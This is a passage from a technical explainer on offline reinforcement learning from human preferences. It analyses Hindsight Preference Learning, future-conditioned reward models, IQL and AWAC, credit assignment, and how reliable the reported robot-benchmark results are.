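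The reward network may also have to score combinations of steps and futures that no rater saw. In one of the experiments, the preference dataset for the hopping robot had 100 pairs of 100-step clips, or 20,000 steps, each with one recorded future. The unlabelled dataset had a million steps, and scoring each step with 20 codes required 20 million conditional rewards. Many of these combinations will be close to something in the rated clips, but some may not be.

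In the tea example, every rated recording continued with the robot carrying the cup. If the robot sets the cup down in 70% of the unlabelled recordings, a good prior will give that future a probability of about 70%. Most of the label for gripping the handle then comes from the reward for a grip followed by setting the cup down, which the comparisons never constrained. A more accurate prior makes this worse because it gives more weight to that unconstrained reward. Averaging can correct the odds of futures that appeared in the preference dataset, as it does for the gamble, but it can't recover how raters would judge futures that didn't appear.

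Like a Markovian model, the future-conditioned model has to extrapolate to unfamiliar states and actions, but it also has to extrapolate to unfamiliar futures, even when the state and action are familiar. One safeguard would be to measure how unusual a combination of state, action and code is, and lower the reward or ask for more ratings when the combination is too unusual. Gao and colleagues mention that the auto-encoder could be used to estimate uncertainty, but they haven't explored this.

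### Keeping only what helps to predict value

The auto-encoder is trained to preserve everything that helps to rebuild the future, whether or not raters care about it. If the robot's arm swings a lot while it walks, the code will use some of its limited capacity to represent the arm.

Guez, Viola and colleagues (2020), in *Value-driven Hindsight Modelling*, instead choose the features by their usefulness. In their example of a baseball pitcher, the flight of the ball and the batter's reaction help to explain the result of a pitch, while the spectators' movements are hard to predict and don't matter.

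Their method first trains a *hindsight value function*, which predicts the return from the current state and a few features of the next k observations. These features pass through a narrow layer, so training tends to keep the ones that help predict the return. A second network then learns to predict the features from the current state alone, because an agent can't observe the future while acting. Its predictions become an additional input to the ordinary value function. Adding this method to an existing agent raised its median human-normalised score on 57 Atari games from 833% to 965%.

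Predicting the features has to be easy enough for this to help. Guez and colleagues prove a condition for the case where the value is a linear function of the features. Let L be the squared error of an ordinary value estimate, and suppose that access to the future reduces it to CL, with C below one half. If ω is the vector of weights on the features, the method improves on the ordinary estimate whenever the error in predicting the features is below

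$$\frac{(1-2C)\,L}{2\lVert\omega\rVert^2}.$$

With C = 0.1 and weights of length 1, the features can have an error of up to 0.4L. If the window is too long, the features may encode the return, and predicting them is then at least as hard as predicting the value directly. This is one reason they use a short window and few features.

The approach doesn't transfer directly to preference learning, because the unlabelled dataset has no returns to predict. We could train the code on the raters' choices instead, but then a few hundred comparisons would have to determine both which features matter and how much reward to assign them. Reconstructing the future is a less relevant task, but it can use every recording.

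Guez and colleagues also predict only the average features, not a distribution over them. That is enough if the reward is linear in the features, but not in general. If a robot passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, its average path goes into the obstacle. The reward for that path is a poor guide to the average reward for the two real ones. Drawing several codes from a prior avoids this problem.

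### Removing information about the action

Separating an agent's skill from its luck requires a different kind of code. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) proposed estimating how relevant an action was, given the outcome that followed, instead of how the action affects future returns. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) developed a method in which the code contains information about the future but none about the action the agent is evaluating.

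They illustrate it with Alice, a child who plays football with strangers. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan turns out to be very good and wins them the game. If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, the expected result before the game is about 0, so an ordinary algorithm treats the win as one point better than expected and reinforces everything Alice did. If the expected result also accounts for Megan's skill, which Alice learned only during the game, it is close to +1. The win is then hardly better than expected, and Alice's actions get almost no credit.

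This works only if the code contains no information about Alice's action. Otherwise, the expected result would already include the effect of that action, and subtracting it would remove the credit she deserved. Mesnard and colleagues therefore train a separate network to predict the action from the state and code, and train the code so that this prediction is no better than one from the state alone. They prove that, when the code and action are independent given the state, the expected policy update stays correct and the variance of the estimated advantage is no higher than without the code.

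One test of this method used a task in which an agent has to match a number between −10 and 10. The reward is the negative squared error plus random noise, and the agent then receives feedback that mixes the number, its answer and the noise. As the noise increased, an ordinary algorithm did much worse, while this method was largely unaffected. Its performance collapsed when the independence requirement was weakened, because the code then revealed the action, so the algorithm attributed the result to chance and had little left to learn from. At very low noise, even the full method lost some performance because the code still contained a little information about the action.

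Gao and colleagues don't need this independence. Their reward network receives the action anyway, and they average over codes rather than subtract a prediction based on one. But the prior does have to take in the action. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a general value that depends on the state, the action and any property of the future, with the independent code of Mesnard and colleagues as a special case. In the general case, the odds of a code z after action a follow from Bayes' rule:

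$$p(z\mid s,a)=p(z\mid s)\,\frac{P(a\mid s,z)}{\pi(a\mid s)},$$

where π is the policy that chose the action and $P(a\mid s,z)$ is the probability that the agent took it, given the code.

Suppose an agent chooses between the gamble and the safe action at random. Before it chooses, it has a 5% chance of ending up in the good state, 45% in the bad state and 50% in the neutral state. Averaging the gamble's reward with these probabilities would give half the weight to a gamble that ends in the neutral state, which never happens. The fraction in the formula is 2 for the good and bad states and 0 for the neutral state, so multiplying by it gives the correct probabilities of 10%, 90% and 0%. A prior conditioned on the action learns these probabilities directly.

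An independent code would still have the advantage of letting us score two actions under the same luck. For example, we could ask how gripping the rim would have turned out if somebody had bumped the robot's arm in the same way. Mesnard and colleagues also show how to get such a code from a variational auto-encoder. A single code drawn from the encoder is independent of the action if the prior receives only the state, the model is perfect and the encoder gives the exact probabilities of each code. The codes of Gao and colleagues don't have this property, so a code that means "bumped" after one action may mean something else after another.

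### Removing information about chance

The gambling example comes from *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022), where it supports almost the opposite design. There, the gamble pays 100 with a probability of 1%, and the safe action always pays 10. The paper studies policies that receive a description of the desired future and imitate the recorded actions that led to it. Such a policy gambles when given a desired return of 100, because every recording with that return began with the gamble. Its average return is then 1, less than the 10 it would get from the safe action.

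Less extreme gambles can also cause problems. Suppose one slot machine pays out 90% of the time but accounts for 10% of the recorded plays, while another pays out 10% of the time and accounts for the other 90%. Wins on each machine make up 9% of all plays. A policy that imitates only the winning plays therefore chooses each machine equally often, although the first pays out nine times as often as the second.

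Yang and colleagues therefore require the code to contain no information about the next state or reward beyond what can be inferred from the history and current action. The code can describe what the agent goes on to do, but not how chance events turn out. When using the policy, they draw many codes from a prior, estimate the return for each and follow the best one. They prove that, with perfect training and recordings that reflect the real environment, the policy's average return equals the return predicted from its code. In the slot-machine task, their method learned to choose the better machine. On a simulated frozen lake where the agent sometimes slips sideways, the method still performed reasonably when 70% of the recorded actions were random, while policies that used ordinary auto-encoder codes did little better than plain imitation.

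They also argue that no KL weight solves the problem for an ordinary auto-encoder. With a weight of 1 or more, the code can't carry enough information about different behaviours, and with a lower weight, it also carries information about chance. The weight of 0.1 that Gao and colleagues use is too low by this standard, but it suits their purpose because they average over the codes instead of picking the best one. If the code contained nothing about chance, the reward network couldn't tell a winning gamble from a losing one, and the future-conditioned model would make the same mistake as the Markovian one.

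*Beyond Reward* also describes a policy that takes a code as input, but uses the raters' preferences to find the best code, without fitting a separate reward function. Picking a code this way seems to carry the same risk if the code contains information about luck.

In *Dichotomy of Control*, Yang and colleagues point out that a good policy should average over chance but choose the best of its own actions. The prior of Gao and colleagues still averages over both chance and actions, so the averaged rewards can reflect actions that the new policy would not take. If the behaviour policy usually sets the cup down after gripping the handle, the reward for gripping the handle mostly reflects setting the cup down, even if the new policy would always carry it to the table.

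The prior's dependence on the behaviour policy may matter more than luck in some of the benchmarks. The hopping robot's simulator is deterministic by default, and Yang and colleagues had to add noise to make it unpredictable. In the standard version, the same state and sequence of actions always lead to the same future, so the prior averages over what the behaviour policy might do next, which is what the new policy is supposed to change.

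Any model that generates futures could replace the auto-encoder, including a diffusion model, a learned simulator (a *world model*) or, for text, a language model that describes what might happen next. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024) already uses a world model in preference learning, but to weight states rather than to average over futures. A world model could simulate the new policy's later actions, so the average could change as the policy improves. But it would have to predict the robot's motion step by step, and Guez and colleagues warn that a model of everything may make its errors where accuracy matters most for the task. The new policy would also lead to futures that raters have never compared, so the reward network would still have to extrapolate to some of them even if the simulation were more accurate.

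## Training a policy on the averaged reward

The last stage of the pipeline is ordinary offline reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues label every step in the unlabelled dataset once with an averaged reward. Each record then holds a state, an action, a reward and the next state, which is all an offline algorithm needs. The labels stay fixed even as the new policy moves away from the behaviour policy whose futures they average over.

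A small invented task illustrates the consequences. An agent first chooses between actions L and R. L leads to a state with a good move worth 10 and a bad move worth 0, and the behaviour policy makes the good move only 10% of the time. R leads to a state with a single move, worth 2. Without a discount, the best plan is L followed by the good move, for a total of 10.

### Implicit Q-learning

Ordinary Q-learning sets the Q-value of a step to its reward plus the discounted Q-value of the best next action. In offline training, some possible next actions don't appear in the recordings, so the network has to extrapolate their values. Taking the highest value tends to select overestimates.

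Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid this by evaluating only recorded actions. Their algorithm, IQL, trains a Q-network and a value network V on the dataset D with two losses:

$$L_V=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\ell_\tau\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)\right],\qquad \ell_\tau(u)=\begin{cases}\tau u^2 & \text{if } u\ge 0\\ (1-\tau)\,u^2 & \text{if } u<0\end{cases}$$

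$$L_Q=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim D}\left[\big(\bar r_\psi(s,a)+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)\big)^2\right].$$

When τ is 0.5, V is the average Q-value of the recorded actions. With a higher τ, setting V too low costs more than setting it too high, so V rises towards the Q-value of the best recorded action. Statisticians call the result an *expectile*. In the state after L, V solves 0.1τ(10 − V) = 0.9(1 − τ)V, which gives these values:

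| τ | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the state after L | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 |

Gao and colleagues set the expectile to 0.7 for the hopping and walking robots and 0.75 for the other tasks. At these settings, L would only just beat R even with the true rewards, because a move that makes up 10% of the recordings has a limited effect on the expectile.

A second step turns these values into a policy. It imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those with a high advantage, by maximising

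$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\exp\big(\beta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))\big)\log\pi(a\mid s)\right].$$

Setting β = 0 gives plain imitation. Gao and colleagues list a β of 0.333 and cap the weights at 100. With that β, the good move in the state after L gets 28 times the weight of the bad one, which raises the good move's probability from 10% to 76%.

Doubling every reward has the same effect on these weights as doubling β, apart from the cap. This matters for learned rewards because their size depends partly on how long the reward model trained. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports that IQL's total score fell by 17.2% without reward normalisation and by 16.2% with a high τ. IQL is still in use, for example in *Whole-Body Mobile Manipulation using Offline Reinforcement Learning on Sub-optimal Controllers* (2026).

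### AWAC

Gao and colleagues repeated their benchmark with a second algorithm, advantage-weighted actor-critic, and their method scored highest on average with both algorithms. Nair, Gupta and colleagues designed advantage-weighted actor-critic in *AWAC* (2020) for robots that learn from recordings first and then keep practising, but in this benchmark it learns only from recordings.

The "critic" is a Q-network, and the "actor" is the policy. The critic's target uses actions that the current policy would take:

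$$y=\bar r_\psi(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')}\left[Q(s',a')\right].$$

The actor should take actions with a high advantage A while staying close to the behaviour policy μ. If closeness means a limit on the KL divergence, the exact solution is

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\propto\mu(a\mid s)\exp\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\lambda}\right),$$

where a smaller λ allows a larger departure from the recordings. Nair and colleagues fit the policy network to this solution by weighting recorded actions by exp(A/λ), so they never have to model μ. This is IQL's policy step with β = 1/λ. The algorithms differ in how they compute the values.

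Gao and colleagues consider AWAC a harder test of a reward model than IQL. IQL learns its values without using the policy, and they suspect that this hides some faults in the rewards. Its result can also depend on the choice of τ. In AWAC, a wrong reward changes the policy, the new policy changes the critic's targets, and these change the policy again.

But AWAC can also fail for reasons unrelated to the reward. Its critic has to evaluate the policy's own actions, some of which may be missing from the recordings, and errors in those evaluations carry over into the critic's later training targets. Nair and colleagues showed how serious this can be with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm without AWAC's constraint, which learned a simulated running task about as slowly with the recordings as without them. A low score with AWAC is therefore harder to interpret than a difference in scores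 between policies trained with AWAC on two different reward models.

### Why the sign of the reward matters

The hopping and walking tasks end when the robot falls, so adding a constant to every step's reward can change the best policy, even though the constant cancels out of the comparisons. If the reward is −1 at every step, the robot does best by falling early to end the episode, but if it is +1, the robot does best by staying upright.

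For these two robots, Gao and colleagues put a *ReLU* at the output of every reward model they compare. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged, so no step's reward can be negative. They describe this as scaling rewards to between 0 and 1, although a ReLU sets no upper limit. Without the ReLU, the trained policies performed much worse on some of the tasks.

The paper acknowledges that the ReLU builds an assumption into the reward. The assumption happens to suit these robots, because their true reward includes a bonus for staying up. Some of what the policies learn about not falling may therefore come from the ReLU rather than from the raters.

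They suspect that the *survival instinct* of offline algorithms explains the failures without a ReLU. In their account, negative rewards lead the agent to end the episode through dangerous actions that the recordings don't contain. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses the term for nearly the opposite effect. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained policies for the hopping robot with zero, random and negated true rewards. The policies often did much better than the behaviour policy and kept the robot upright for longer. They found similar results with several algorithms, including IQL, on dozens of datasets.

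Li and colleagues attribute this to the combination of the algorithms and the data. Offline algorithms are pessimistic about actions that lead outside the recordings, so they favour policies that stay inside them. Many datasets also contain longer recordings of good behaviour than of bad, because a fall or a crash cuts a recording short. A policy that stays inside the data therefore avoids falling or crashing, whatever rewards it is trained on.

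Both accounts can be right, depending on how an algorithm values episodes that end early. In a grid world with lava, Li and colleagues used an algorithm that assigns the lowest possible return to recordings that stop early, so negated rewards did no harm. If an algorithm instead gives the end of an episode a value of zero, any recorded fall looks better than a long run of negative rewards. This seems a likelier explanation for IQL than unrecorded actions, because IQL never evaluates those actions when learning its values.

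### What the averaged reward measures

The offline algorithm treats each label as the reward for one step and adds up the later rewards itself. But a future-conditioned reward may already include some of what happens later. Suppose the reward network spreads each true reward r* over the window, with weights w₀ to w_k that add up to 1. The averaged reward is then

$$\bar r(s_t,a_t)=\sum_{j=0}^{k}w_j\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[r^*(s_{t+j},a_{t+j})\mid s_t,a_t\right].$$

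If w₀ is 1, the averaged reward is the true reward. Otherwise, it is a short look-ahead under the behaviour policy. The value function adds a second look-ahead, so a later event counts both in the labels of earlier steps, weighted by its probability under the behaviour policy, and in its own label, weighted by its probability under the new policy.

The shares add up to one, so this double counting doesn't inflate the totals. But the new policy can't improve the share that has moved to earlier steps. The next table compares the true rewards in the invented task with the labels after half or all of the credit moves back one step. The last column shows potential shaping for comparison, with Φ = 1 for the state after L.

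| | True rewards | Half moved back | All moved back | Potential shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Good move after L | 10 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| Bad move after L | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Move after R | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Best total after L | 10 | 5.5 | 1 | 10 |
| Total after R | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Value of L under IQL, τ = 0.7 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.1 |

When all the credit moves back, L earns 10 if the good move follows and 0 if the bad one does. Under the behaviour policy, this averages to 1. The good and bad moves now earn the same reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer the good one, and an algorithm that maximises the total wrongly picks R. When half the credit moves back, the best total is 5.5 for L and 2 for R, so the algorithm picks L. It does so whenever less than 89% of the credit moves back.

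The comparisons can't prevent this, because L followed by the good move totals 10 before averaging, however the credit is split between them. A table of rewards that starts at zero would split the credit equally, as in the half-moved column, but a neural network may split it differently.

Even with an equal split, IQL can rank R above L. At τ = 0.7, the value of L drops to 1.5, and τ would have to exceed about 0.79 for IQL to rank L higher. AWAC with λ = 3, which weights actions as strongly as a β of 0.333, gives L a value of 2.35 and still ranks it above R. The same labels can therefore lead to different choices even when neither algorithm makes an estimation error.

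Longer windows move more credit. Suppose L comes k steps before the good move, with no decisions in between, and the table spreads the credit evenly over the k + 1 steps. With k = 5, the best total after L is 2.5. With k = 8, it is 2, the same as for R, and with longer windows R has the higher total. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop in performance at large k to the auto-encoder, but this shift of credit may also contribute.

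Experiments with other methods suggest that the problem occurs when later decisions matter. Kostrikov and colleagues tested algorithms that estimate the value of the behaviour policy and improve the policy only once. These algorithms worked on simulated walking and running but did very poorly in mazes where the agent has to combine parts of several mediocre recordings. Labels based on only the next five steps should do less damage, since the value function still accounts for everything after those steps.

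Averaging is harmless when the futures differ only by chance. After the gamble, the agent takes the same final action whether it wins or loses, so a new policy has no later choice to improve. Moving all the credit for winning and losing back to the gamble would then give the gamble its correct expected value.

### Why averaging is not potential shaping

Potential shaping can move reward to earlier steps without changing the best policy, as Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999. Li and colleagues note that it also preserves the ranking of all policies. In the table's last column, L gains 1 because it leads to a state with Φ = 1, and both moves in that state lose 1. The good move is still 10 points better than the bad one, and the best total after L is still 10.

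A potential depends only on the state, so potential-based shaping subtracts the same amount from every action there. Averaged rewards can subtract different amounts from actions at the later step. When all the credit moves back, the good move loses 10 and the bad move loses nothing, while L gains only their average. Neither the preference loss nor the averaging forces these amounts to be equal, so the guarantee for potential-based shaping doesn't apply. A similar question arises when a reward model has learned something closer to an advantage, because an advantage also includes later consequences.

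The averaged rewards still add up to the right expected total for the behaviour policy if the conditional rewards add up to the right total on every trajectory, the prior is exact, and there is no discount. For example, choosing L and then following the behaviour policy is worth 1 in every column of the table. The error appears when the new policy acts differently from the behaviour policy, which is the purpose of training it.

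### Averaged and realised futures

If each recorded step is labelled with the conditional reward for the future that actually followed, the label is a single-sample estimate of the averaged reward. This estimate needs no prior, so a badly fitted one can't bias it. In the gambling example, the gamble's labels would still average −0.75 over many recordings.

Single labels are noisier, varying more than four times as much as averages over 20 codes. IQL's Q-loss can average out this noise if the network has to give similar steps similar values. If the network instead fits each recording separately, the policy step favors actions that got high labels by chance.

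Suppose the recordings contain as many gambles as safe actions, and ignore the reward for the final step. Winning gambles have a Q-value of 1.5, losing ones −1.0 and safe actions −0.5. With β = 1, the average weight is 0.78 for a gamble and 0.61 for a safe action, so a policy trained on these noisy labels gambles 56% of the time. With averaged labels, it gambles 44% of the time. The difference arises because the exponential adds more weight to the rare wins than it removes from the common losses. With β = 0.333, the policy would slightly favour the safe action even with the noisy labels.

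Kostrikov and colleagues designed IQL to avoid a similar problem. Taking an expectile directly over rewards plus next values would favour an action that once had a "lucky" transition into a good state. They therefore average over random transitions in the Q-network and apply the expectile only across actions. Reward labels based on realised futures can reintroduce the effect of luck.

Online methods can make better use of the realised future. An agent that keeps acting can try the gamble again, so new losses correct for an early win. The futures it collects also come from its current policy, so they can include the good move once the policy has learned to make it. Variance still slows learning, however. In the running task, Nair and colleagues found that methods relying on realised returns learned about ten times more slowly than actor-critic methods. Those returns covered far more than five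 steps, so variance should be less of a problem with a short window.

### Errors that stitching exposes

Much of an offline algorithm's advantage over imitation comes from joining pieces of different recordings, but this also exposes errors in the reward that no comparison has tested. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a small network of routes. Each route starts at state 1 or 2, passes through 3 or 4 and ends at 5 or 6.

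The recordings contain the routes 1–3–5, 1–4–6, 2–4–5 and 2–4–6. The best route from state 1 is 1–3–5. Suppose the reward model gives the move from 4 to 5 a reward of 3 instead of the true 2. This error makes 1–4–5 look best, so an algorithm that maximises the return joins the first half of 1–4–6 to the second half of 2–4–5, even though no rater compared the resulting route. Overestimates do more harm than underestimates here because the algorithm searches for high returns.

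Tu and colleagues limit the stitching. Their policy is a Decision Transformer, which learns to imitate recorded actions given the return that followed them. Given a high target return in state 1, it should follow the better of the two recorded routes. They add a training term that favours actions with high Q-values and steadily increase its weight, so the policy learns to follow good recordings before it learns to depart from them.

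| Average score | IQL | Decision Transformer | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine walking, hopping and running datasets | 73.3 | 67.5 | 82.9 |
| Six robot-hand datasets | 38.1 | 41.3 | 49.1 |

All three use rewards learned from human comparisons. On the first group, giving up most of the stitching did more harm than good, while combining both approaches did best. These results don't isolate the effect of stitching errors, because the IQL scores for that group come from an earlier benchmark and the combined method also normalises and averages several reward models. Its average score fell to 80.3 without that normalisation and to 79.6 when the weight on the Q-values stayed constant.

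Averaged rewards would probably make the stitched route in the route example look less attractive. Every recording that goes from state 1 to state 4 ends at 6, so a prior that has learned this gives the first move a reward that reflects the poor ending. The same bias towards recorded futures that hides the good move after L would here keep the agent from relying on an overestimated reward. The recordings alone can't show which of the two situations the agent is in.

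### How many labelled trajectories a policy needs

Whether trajectory labels suffice at all is a separate question from how to spread them over steps. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study tasks with H steps, in which each step has a hidden reward between 0 and 1. Each recorded trajectory carries one noisy label whose average is the true total. They prove that a suitable algorithm needs on the order of

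$$\frac{H^4\,C}{\varepsilon^2}$$

trajectories to find a policy whose expected total is within ε of the best, ignoring logarithmic factors.

C measures how well the recordings cover the best policy. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the best policy reaches that state and takes that action to how often the behaviour policy does. If the behaviour policy in the invented task picks L half the time, it reaches the good move in 5% of recordings, so C is 20.

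Ren and Xie prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. Their example is a chain with one state per step, two actions and deterministic transitions, so the difficulty comes only from combining H rewards into one label. With a reward for every step, the known lower bound is of order H³/ε². For 100 steps and a policy within 10 points of the best, these formulas give about a million trajectories with one label each, or 10,000 with a reward for every step, ignoring constants and coverage.

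For each policy it considers, the algorithm behind the upper bound searches for a reward model and value function that fit the data but make the policy look as bad as possible compared with the recorded behaviour. It then improves the policy against that pessimistic estimate. The guarantee covers the policy's total return, so the learned reward for each step doesn't have to match the true one.

The result extends to comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model, with the same dependence on H and C but with extra constants that depend on how the choice probabilities behave over the possible range of returns. These constants could be large for long trajectories, because a choice between two very different returns gives little information about the size of the difference.

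Learning can take far more trajectories when the outcome isn't a sum of step rewards. Ren and Xie consider an outcome of 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. A behaviour policy that picks between two actions at random covers each correct action well, with C equal to 2. But if only one action is correct at each step, only about one in a million 20-step trajectories gets every step right, and all the others are labelled 0. Their bound implies that any algorithm needs at least about 262,000 trajectories to get within 1/8 of the best success rate at 20 steps, and each further step doubles this minimum.

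Two coefficients help identify the easier cases. The first is large when very different step rewards produce almost the same outcome, as they do when a single failure hides the effect of every other step. The second is large when those differences in step rewards disappear from the one-step targets used to learn values. It is always 1 when the outcome is an ordinary sum of step rewards. If both coefficients are moderate and the outcome has a suitable step-by-step structure, the number of trajectories needed grows only polynomially with H.

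These theorems don't cover the pipeline of Gao and colleagues, because they assume that the labels come from a Markovian reward and that every training trajectory has a label or belongs to a rated pair. For the locomotion tasks, Gao's team used 100 to 500 pairs that human raters had compared for an earlier study, and the rest of the recordings had no labels. So few ratings can work, which suggests that the benchmarks are far from the worst case, and the experiments with wrong rewards show one reason why. The result for sums also doesn't apply if raters judge the overall outcome instead of adding up rewards, and a clip that one mistake can ruin is closer to the all-or-nothing case.

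## What the control experiments measured

Gao and colleagues tested Hindsight Preference Learning (HPL) on eight simulated robot tasks. For each task, they trained policies on rewards from HPL and from older methods, then compared the policies' scores. The earlier experiments with wrong rewards showed that a higher score is only indirect evidence of a better reward.

### Tasks, recordings and ratings

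Hopper is a one-legged robot that should hop forward, and Walker2D is a two-legged robot that should walk. Each has two sets of recordings. "Medium-replay" contains everything a policy did while training to a medium level of skill, and "medium-expert" mixes medium and expert performances in equal parts.

In the two Adroit tasks, the simulated hand turns a pen or hammers a nail. For each task, the "human" dataset has only 25 demonstrations by people. The "cloned" dataset is half demonstrations and half attempts by a policy trained to imitate them.

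In the four Meta-World tasks, a robot arm opens a drawer, presses a button, slides a plate or sweeps an object into a target area. The recorded trajectories come in equal shares from an expert policy, the same policy on other layouts of the task, policies for other tasks, and random actions.

People compared the clips for the locomotion and Adroit tasks, and a script labelled the Meta-World pairs. Each medium-replay dataset and each Meta-World task had 500 labelled pairs, and each medium-expert dataset had 100.

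The experiments compared HPL with four other methods. The first is the standard Markovian reward model, which does not condition on the future. Preference Transformer scores each step using the steps before it and learns how much to weight each step. Inverse Preference Learning writes the reward as Q(s, a) − γ𝔼[V(s′)] and fits the Q-values directly to the comparisons, so it has no separate reward network. The fourth method imitates the preferred clips and does not use the unlabelled dataset. Every method except this last one used IQL to train the policy.

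### The main results

The table gives averages over five random seeds, with ten test episodes per seed. On the first eight datasets, a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. The Meta-World scores are success rates, given as percentages.

| Dataset | True rewards | Imitation | Markovian | Preference Transformer | Inverse Preference Learning | HPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 97.4 | 22.2 | 64.3 ± 18.2 | 77.4 | 56.1 | 83.0 ± 14.4 |
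| Hopper, medium-expert | 107.4 | 5.2 | 86.3 ± 21.6 | 78.7 | 67.8 | 104.0 ± 7.7 |
| Walker2D, medium-replay | 82.2 | 9.0 | 69.5 ± 1.7 | 64.0 | 42.3 | 64.1 ± 8.9 |
| Walker2D, medium-expert | 111.7 | 0.4 | 90.8 ± 9.0 | 102.2 | 106.1 | 108.9 ± 0.5 |
| Pen, human | 78.5 | 36.4 | 14.1 ± 9.0 | 11.2 | 11.5 | 70.9 ± 23.2 |
| Pen, cloned | 83.4 | 31.1 | 13.8 ± 4.8 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 33.1 ± 19.6 |
| Hammer, human | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 ± 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 4.3 ± 4.7 |
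| Hammer, cloned | 1.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 ± 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 ± 0.0 |
| Drawer-open | – | 42 | 92 ± 10 | 39 | 54 | 95 ± 7 |
| Button-press | – | 26 | 61 ± 4 | 38 | 58 | 70 ± 14 |
| Plate-slide | – | 26 | 38 ± 8 | 29 | 34 | 43 ± 13 |
| Sweep-into | – | 24 | 31 ± 10 | 22 | 14 | 37 ± 11 |

HPL scores highest among the learned methods on ten of the twelve datasets. It scores below the Markovian reward on Walker2D medium-replay and below two other methods on Hammer cloned. The Hammer results are weak evidence about any reward model, because even policies trained on the true rewards could barely use the hammer.

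Many of HPL's leads are small relative to the noise. If the ± figures are standard deviations across the five seeds, HPL's lead over the Markovian reward is less than 1.5 standard errors on every Meta-World task. On the two Hopper datasets, the lead is 18 to 19 points but slightly under two standard errors. The clearest leads are on Walker2D medium-expert, at about 4.5 standard errors, and on Pen human, at about 5. On Pen cloned, HPL clearly beats the other preference methods but is only 2 points ahead of imitation.

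Gao and colleagues then replaced IQL with AWAC. The next table compares HPL's average in each group of four datasets with the best competitor's.

| Group | HPL with IQL | Best competitor with IQL | HPL with AWAC | Best competitor with AWAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper and Walker2D | 90.0 | 80.6 (Preference Transformer) | 89.7 | 79.1 (Preference Transformer) |
| Adroit | 27.2 | 17.6 (imitation) | 21.5 | 17.4 (imitation) |
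| Meta-World | 61% | 56% (Markovian) | 64% | 55% (Markovian) |

Replacing IQL with AWAC barely changes the averages for locomotion and Meta-World, so HPL's lead doesn't seem to depend on IQL. Individual results do change. HPL now scores lower than Preference Transformer on Walker2D medium-replay (71.2 against 77.6), the Markovian reward on button-press (69% against 78%) and Inverse Preference Learning on plate-slide (47% against 52%). Its score on Pen human drops from 70.9 to 44.7.

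### How reliable the baselines are

Gao and colleagues reimplemented the three older preference methods. They also listed the locomotion scores from the papers that introduced Preference Transformer and Inverse Preference Learning. Each cell below gives the published score first and the score from the reimplementation second.

| Dataset | Markovian | Preference Transformer | Inverse Preference Learning | HPL |
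|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 11.6 / 64.3 | 84.5 / 77.4 | 73.6 / 56.1 | 83.0 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 57.8 / 86.3 | 69.0 / 78.7 | 74.5 / 67.8 | 104.0 |
| Walker2D, medium-replay | 72.1 / 69.5 | 71.3 / 64.0 | 59.9 / 42.3 | 64.1 |
| Walker2D, medium-expert | 108.3 / 90.8 | 110.1 / 102.2 | 108.5 / 106.1 | 108.9 |

Reimplementing the Markovian reward raised its score on Hopper medium-replay by 53 points, far more than any lead HPL has in this table. According to the paper, design choices such as reward normalisation can have a large effect. HPL beats every published and reimplemented score on only one dataset, Hopper medium-expert. The best competing scores on each row average 88.3, compared with 90.0 for HPL. Choosing the best of six scores favours the competitors, but the comparison shows how much HPL's 9.4-point lead depends on the implementation.

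The gain on Walker2D medium-expert is one of those that are no longer clear. HPL scored 108.9 there, and the published score for the Markovian reward is 108.3.

The two reward models also differed in more than their access to the future. The Markovian network trained for 50,000 updates and had two hidden layers on the locomotion tasks, while HPL's reward network trained for 100,000 updates and had three. Longer training tends to make the learned rewards larger, so some of HPL's lead could come from the scale of its rewards.

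On Pen human, all three older preference methods scored between 11 and 14, well below the 36.4 for imitating the preferred clips. With a reward of zero everywhere, IQL should reduce to imitating the 25 demonstrations, which is sensible when they are recordings of people performing the task. The older methods' rewards therefore seem to have hurt performance, and it isn't obvious why lacking five steps of the future would cause that.

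Gao and colleagues also credit HPL with making good use of a large unlabelled dataset, but its biggest gain over the Markovian reward is on a dataset with 25 trajectories. The gain is a third as large on the cloned version of the same task.

### Ratings and recordings from different policies

In the main experiments, the rated clips and the unlabelled recordings came from the same source, so averaging over futures had no systematic mismatch to correct, unlike in the gambling test with 500 seeds. The leads in the main table must therefore come mostly from something other than correcting such a mismatch.

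In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues deliberately mismatched the data by fitting the reward to clips from one locomotion dataset and using it to label another. For both robots, they used rewards fitted to medium-expert clips to label the medium and medium-replay recordings, and rewards fitted to medium-replay clips to label the medium-expert recordings. They report that HPL beat all the baselines on most of the six combinations and that its policies improved faster and more steadily during training.

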